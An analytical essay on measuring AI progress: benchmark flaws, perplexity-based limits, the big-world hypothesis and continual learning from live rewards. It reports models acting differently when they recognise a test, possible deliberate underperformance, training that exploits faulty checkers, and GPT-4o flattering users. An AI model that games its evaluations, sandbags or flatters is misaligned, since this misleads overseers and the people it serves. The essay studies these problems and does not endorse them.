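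The missing statistics matter most for small benchmarks. If one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 75 of a different 100, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be luck. Faulty questions also limit scores. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, once the most widely quoted test of general knowledge, contain errors. A model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93 per cent, and companies stopped reporting MMLU results soon after their models passed 90 per cent.

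A newer threat to validity is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some safety tests when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Its normal good behaviour in those tests was therefore partly a response to being tested. Recognition probably distorts tests of conduct more than tests of skill, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to prove a theorem, although the model could deliberately do badly. Sampling tasks from real work helps because those tasks contain fewer signs of a test.

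These problems affect how to interpret the widening gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November update supports their view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the recent acceleration in its measures may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

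Other evidence suggests that the gap is not widening everywhere. The GDPval tasks have no automatic checker, yet the share on which models matched experts rose from under half to 83 per cent in about six months. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, and in 2025 agents improved about as quickly on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones. The evidence that a gap exists is strong, but whether it is growing seems to depend on how much of an open-ended task someone has specified beforehand. GDPval's requests describe what to produce, whereas designing a useful evaluation requires first working out what is worth evaluating.

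### Measuring prediction instead of tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure of progress that needs no tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text. The quality of those predictions should therefore track progress in general. To measure it, researchers take text that the model has not seen and average the surprise at each token:

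log-perplexity = average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to this number. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer model as if it were choosing between 2.1.

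This approach is close to the idea behind AIXI, that good prediction is most of what an agent needs. It needs no goal, checker or task distribution, but somebody must still choose the text. OpenAI used its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026), so its figures mainly measure how well the models predict code.

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not propose a value for the first limit. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

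Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/8. If the first model treats the word as one token, its surprise is 2.08 per token. If the second splits the word into two tokens, its average is 1.04 per token, although its prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text.

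There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about choosing between models on perplexity alone. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a language model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, it must get some other sequence wrong despite a very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show how often such sequences occur in ordinary text.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

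OpenAI's figures support the first of these objections. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Over that period, reinforcement learning and other post-training raised METR's time horizons from minutes to hours. A company that reached the limit could continue with more of this training, which teaches models to exploit faulty checkers.

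Perplexity may still give early warning of advances that no existing test would detect. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he writes that he does not know what they will be. Identifying them will require testing models on tasks. Perplexity also describes a model whose training on text has finished, so a model that predicts existing code extremely well may still learn very little from its first month in a job.

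## One unending task in a world larger than the agent, 2024 to 2026

Most AI tests reset the environment after the agent succeeds or fails at a task, whereas an employee's work carries over from one month to the next. Some researchers, many of them at the University of Alberta, think that a list of finite tasks, however long, is the wrong way to specify what a general agent must do. They would give the agent a single task that never ends, in a world too large for it to master.

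*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes an agent that learns only from ordinary experience, meaning its own stream of observations, actions and rewards. It gets no prepared training set and cannot see a simulator's hidden variables. It has no separate training period and never stops learning, because every moment counts equally. Computing power is limited, so an agent that thinks for longer acts later. The plan's twelve research steps lead from simple prediction problems to complete agents, and finally to a system that helps another agent, such as a person, to think and act better.

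### Tracking and converging

The assumption behind this plan is known as the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed gave a talk under that name in March 2023, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), and published a paper on it with Richard Sutton in 2024. The hypothesis is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such an agent cannot perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state. Pei Wang had based his definition of intelligence on a similar assumption.

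An agent that cannot store the whole solution may do better by adapting to its current situation, which researchers call tracking, than by converging on a fixed policy. For example, suppose a robot works in two homes in turn. One family always keeps its mugs on the left, and the other always keeps them on the right. The robot cannot tell the homes apart, and it remembers only the last place where it found a mug.

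| The robot's rule | Correct guesses with ten days in each home (%) | Correct guesses when it changes home daily (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the same side | 50 | 50 |
| Guess where the mugs were last time | 90 | 0 |
| Recognise the home and remember its side | 100 | 100 |

With ten days in each home, the tracking robot is wrong only on the first day after each move. It has to keep learning even though nothing in either home changes, whereas a robot with slightly more memory could learn both homes once and then stop. Tracking fails completely when the robot changes home every day, so it helps only if the near future resembles the recent past.

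The first step of the Alberta Plan studies a numerical version of this problem. The learner predicts a number from several inputs, and the correct relationship drifts over time. After each prediction it adjusts the weight it gives to each input:

new weight = old weight + α × error × input

Suppose the input is 1, the weight is 10 and the correct weight jumps to 20. If α is 0.5, the weight moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. If α is 0.01, the first step only takes it to 10.1. With a large α, the weight follows changes quickly but also reacts to random noise. Experts usually choose α by hand, but Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm that sets a separate α for each input as it learns.

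### Could a large enough model hold the solution?

The opposing view is that models will eventually become large enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* connects this view to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on the same model of reality. If so, an agent with enough varied training might work in the real world without further learning. A supporter of the big world hypothesis can reply that more computing power also lets an agent take in more of the world. Smartphone cameras, for instance, can generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

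The economics paper *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) treats this disagreement as a question of growth rates. If a learner's memory grows faster than the complexity of its world, the world is small, and the best learner's losses fall towards zero. If complexity grows at least as fast as memory, the world is big, and the losses eventually rise even as the learner's memory grows. For example, a robot that doubles its memory while the number of things worth knowing triples has a third less memory for each of them. The result for big worlds assumes that probability is not concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible states, and much of the disagreement is about whether real life meets this condition.

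A world can also be infinite and still have a small solution. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes an agent searching an endless grid for a goal. The agent never sees its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). It only needs to sort its past experience into eight directions of movement to find the goal in nearly the shortest time. An agent that learned this from starting points within three steps of the goal could then find it from a thousand steps away. The paper assumes the agent has found the right eight categories, and how an agent could discover such categories by trial and error remains an open problem.

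The number of facts that affect the agent's decisions therefore matters more than the size of the world. Physics probably compresses well, since the same few laws apply in every home. The places where families keep their aspirin are harder to compress, because no amount of knowledge about other homes would tell a robot where one family keeps it. But this supports a weaker conclusion than the Alberta researchers draw, because a robot with a fixed policy could look for the aspirin and record where it was without changing anything else it has learned.

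A small agent can still learn in a complex world. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) cites a 2022 theorem by Shi Dong and colleagues about a simple learning agent with limited memory. The theorem bounds how far this agent's performance can fall below that of the best unlimited agent, and the bound depends on the limited agent's size and the world's complexity.

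### What a big-world simulator would need

Standard benchmarks are often much smaller than the agents that researchers test on them. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the Atari games run in 128 bytes of working memory, with 4 kilobytes for the program. DeepMind's 2015 agent for these games had 1.7 million adjustable parameters, or about 13,000 for every byte of working memory. This ratio overstates the agent's advantage a little, because 128 bytes can be in 2¹⁰²⁴ different states, far too many to list in a table. However, the agent has ample room for the rules that produce those states.

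Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, proposed two requirements for a better test. One is that extra capacity must always help. They measure capacity, c, by how much information about the past an agent can retain, and they want the lowest achievable prediction error to shrink in proportion to

1 / cᵏ

for some positive k. If k = 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. In existing benchmarks, the benefit fades once an agent is large enough.

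The other requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity must never stop learning. Researchers often keep agents learning by changing the task abruptly. In one popular benchmark, they periodically reshuffle the pixels of handwritten digits. Even an agent with perfect memory would have to learn each new shuffle, and few real changes resemble these shuffles. Kumar and colleagues prefer a world whose rules stay the same, so that an unlimited agent could eventually finish learning while every limited one has to keep replacing old information with new.

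They also proved that an agent's prediction error is the sum of two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and then dropped. Implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in. "Useful" here means useful for predicting the future, so losing the layout of a demolished kitchen doesn't count as forgetting. An agent that has stopped learning forgets nothing, but in a big world it still has error from implasticity.

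Kumar and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A cell becomes white if it and its two neighbors are all white or all black, or if only the left neighbor is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Rule 110 can run any computer program. The agent sees part of the row and has to predict what it will see next, while cells outside its view keep influencing those inside. Deeper neural networks made smaller errors, roughly in the proportion that Kumar and colleagues wanted. But their simulation joined the ends of a finite row, so it only approximated an infinite world.

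### An agent inside its environment

A researcher can make a world too big for an agent by limiting the agent's memory, but raising the limit can remove the problem. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit that no designer has to impose, starting from the fact that a real agent is part of its world. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. An agent inside its environment can't hold such a model, because the model would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself.

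The argument begins with an environment that can run any program and in which every change is local. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next color depends on its present color and the colors of its eight neighbors. Predicting a cell's color two steps ahead requires knowing the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, and predicting further ahead requires a larger block.

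An agent in this world is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output, and the rest for storing its internal state. All of its computing happens through the grid's ordinary rule. A group of 1,000 storage cells can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so there are patterns of behavior it cannot produce. A larger agent can produce more patterns, but it is still finite in an infinite grid. AIXI avoids this limit only by requiring computation that no computer could perform.

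Lewandowski and colleagues then proved that if the rest of the grid can affect the agent only through its input cells, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. The theorem that general agents must encode an accurate model of their environment therefore does not apply to this agent, because it assumes a finite number of states. Even with infinitely many states, whether an agent must learn forever depends on its goal, as the warm-and-cold game shows.

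The goal they propose is interactivity. If K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in universal intelligence, then

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behavior is simple. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past does not make its future easier to describe. A high score requires future behavior that would take a long program to describe from scratch but only a short one given the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the score measures the ability to keep adapting, though they call the idea speculative. But a machine that plays a long, complicated recording over and over would also score well without adapting to anything.

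Since K is uncomputable, their practical version uses prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 4, 4 and 4 and the learning copy's are 4, 2 and 1, the score is 12 − 7 = 5. A predictor that never changes would score zero because its two copies would be identical, so the need for endless learning comes from how they defined the score as well as from the size of the world.

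In the experiment, a neural network chose actions to keep this score high. Deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, sustained a high score. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. Networks with ReLU units, a common kind that replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern.

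The result is evidence that standard nonlinear networks can have trouble with never-ending learning, but it doesn't show that linear networks make better agents. The agent in the experiment observed only its own actions, so it had no outside world to learn about. The predictor was also linear, which may have favored a linear policy.

### Foraging without end

Tang and colleagues built Forager to study the same problem in a world that contains objects. An agent walks around a grid, collecting good mushrooms and avoiding bad ones. The grid wraps around at the edges, so it seems endless to an agent that sees only the squares nearby. Forager runs at up to 100,000 steps per second.

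One test varied how far the agent could see. Morels worth 30 points each grew back slowly on one side of the grid, and mushrooms worth 1 point grew back quickly on the other. With a wide view, DQN, the learning method from DeepMind's 2015 Atari work, did about as well as a search program that could see the whole grid. With a view only seven squares across, it rarely checked on the morels. With a view three or five squares across, it wandered aimlessly.

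In another test, the good mushrooms moved to the opposite side every 250,000 steps without warning. DQN and another standard algorithm, PPO, both fell well short of the search program, and PPO got worse with each change, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. When Tang and colleagues stopped the learning halfway through, both agents did even worse, because they could then collect mushrooms only on the side where they had last been learning. This is direct evidence that they had been tracking.

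Six published remedies for loss of plasticity gave mixed results, and only pulling the network's weights back towards their starting values helped both algorithms. Adding memory helped more. A running average of recent rewards improved both agents, and a version of PPO with a learned memory performed almost as well as the search program. This version also did worse when its learning stopped, so memory had not replaced tracking. In principle, an agent with a good enough memory could learn the pattern of changes and then stop learning, like the robot that recognises both homes.

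The hardest version is meant to prevent this. Each of its four areas has its own species of mushroom, whose value keeps fluctuating. After the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different color and value replaces it. Every version of PPO stopped improving early in a run of 10 million steps and scored below the search programs, which had the unfair advantage of knowing the current rewards. The supply of new species never ends, but a programmer decided that species can differ only in color and value.

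### Learning during a test, or before it

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that an agent with a single, continuous life should have, including lasting memory, limited storage and the ability to weigh competing goals. The agent should get no signal when one task ends and another begins, and no reset that undoes its mistakes. Its designers should not tune its settings on a complete lifetime, because an agent with only one life could not benefit from that. Meinert and colleagues know of no published agent that has shown all ten properties together, and they propose a small persistent world for testing many of them at once.

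Large pretrained models make small tests of this kind hard to interpret. A language model in Forager might read that purple mushrooms have started to reduce its score and switch to orange ones, with no change to its parameters. It had already learned in pretraining that foods can be good or bad and that conditions change. It might pass a small continual-learning benchmark this way while learning little or nothing that lasts. Leading models became very good at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 using their own notes and preserved reasoning.

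Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept any kind of adaptation, including a model's use of what it has just read. Freezing the parameters, as Tang and colleagues did, would miss that kind of adaptation. A fairer test would run the same model with its notes erased at intervals, and again with its parameters frozen, to measure how much the notes and the parameter updates each contribute. The difference matters over several years, even if the owner of a kitchen may not care which kind of learning the robot uses. By then the notes may be too long to read, and the robot has to decide what to keep.

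### Rewards from measured effects

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Sutton argue that AI will soon learn mainly from its own experience. In their account, people have trained language models on short exchanges and rewarded them for answers that a person likes. This limits what the models can learn, because a rater may not recognise a strategy better than any they know. Silver and Sutton want agents that act over months or years and learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

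The user would still state the goal. For "improve my fitness", a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one reward. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The network would adjust to the user's later satisfaction or complaints, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

This would help with the bakery's website. An agent that learned from sales could try different pages and discover the demand for wedding cakes, even if the owner had forgotten to mention them.

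Silver and Sutton offer AlphaProof as early evidence. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more with a proof checker. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that AI can go beyond what people had already proved. But AlphaProof practised on separate problems with exact answers, and the language models behind many of the newer results began with human text. These results are good evidence for learning by practice, but they do little to show that an agent needs one unending stream of it.

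Live experience is also slow. Suppose 1,000 people visit the bakery's website each week and 5 per cent of them place an order. By the usual statistical standards, an agent would have to show each of two versions of the site to about 8,000 people to detect a rise to 6 per cent, so one comparison would take 16 weeks. OpenAI's robot hand could get its thousands of years of practice only in simulation. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time and suggest this could limit how fast AI improves itself.

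Mistakes in live use cost money and can harm people, and live experiments are hard to repeat. Tang and colleagues ran each Forager experiment 30 times, but the bakery cannot rerun December to find out whether a rise in sales came from the new page or from Christmas.

### Models that learn from their users

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue these ideas. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so its confidence is not strong evidence that the approach will work. An agent that starts this way must find its first rewards by chance, which is why OpenAI's Universe failed.

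Other companies keep the pretrained model and update it from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described its method in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and trained the next version on the results, all within about two hours. In its explanation, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

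0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Cursor could learn this quickly because it had a huge number of users who reacted within seconds. Each suggestion was still a separate small task, and people at Cursor chose the 25 per cent.

A badly chosen reward signal can do damage quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up usually records how someone felt when they read an answer, before they could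 find out whether the advice worked.

Rewards based on measured effects would be harder to raise through flattery, but they can mislead in other ways. An agent can raise exam results by drilling past papers, or a bakery's sales by promising deliveries the bakery cannot make. Silver and Sutton expect users' complaints to correct such rewards over time, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees a perfect match with what people want. They also warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. A model that keeps learning adds to this problem, because the safety tests before its release examined an earlier version.

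The correction also depends on somebody noticing what the signal leaves out. An agent rewarded for sales might fill the bakery's calendar with wedding cakes, even on Sundays, which the baker wanted to keep free. The sales figures would look excellent, so the problem would go uncorrected until the baker complained.
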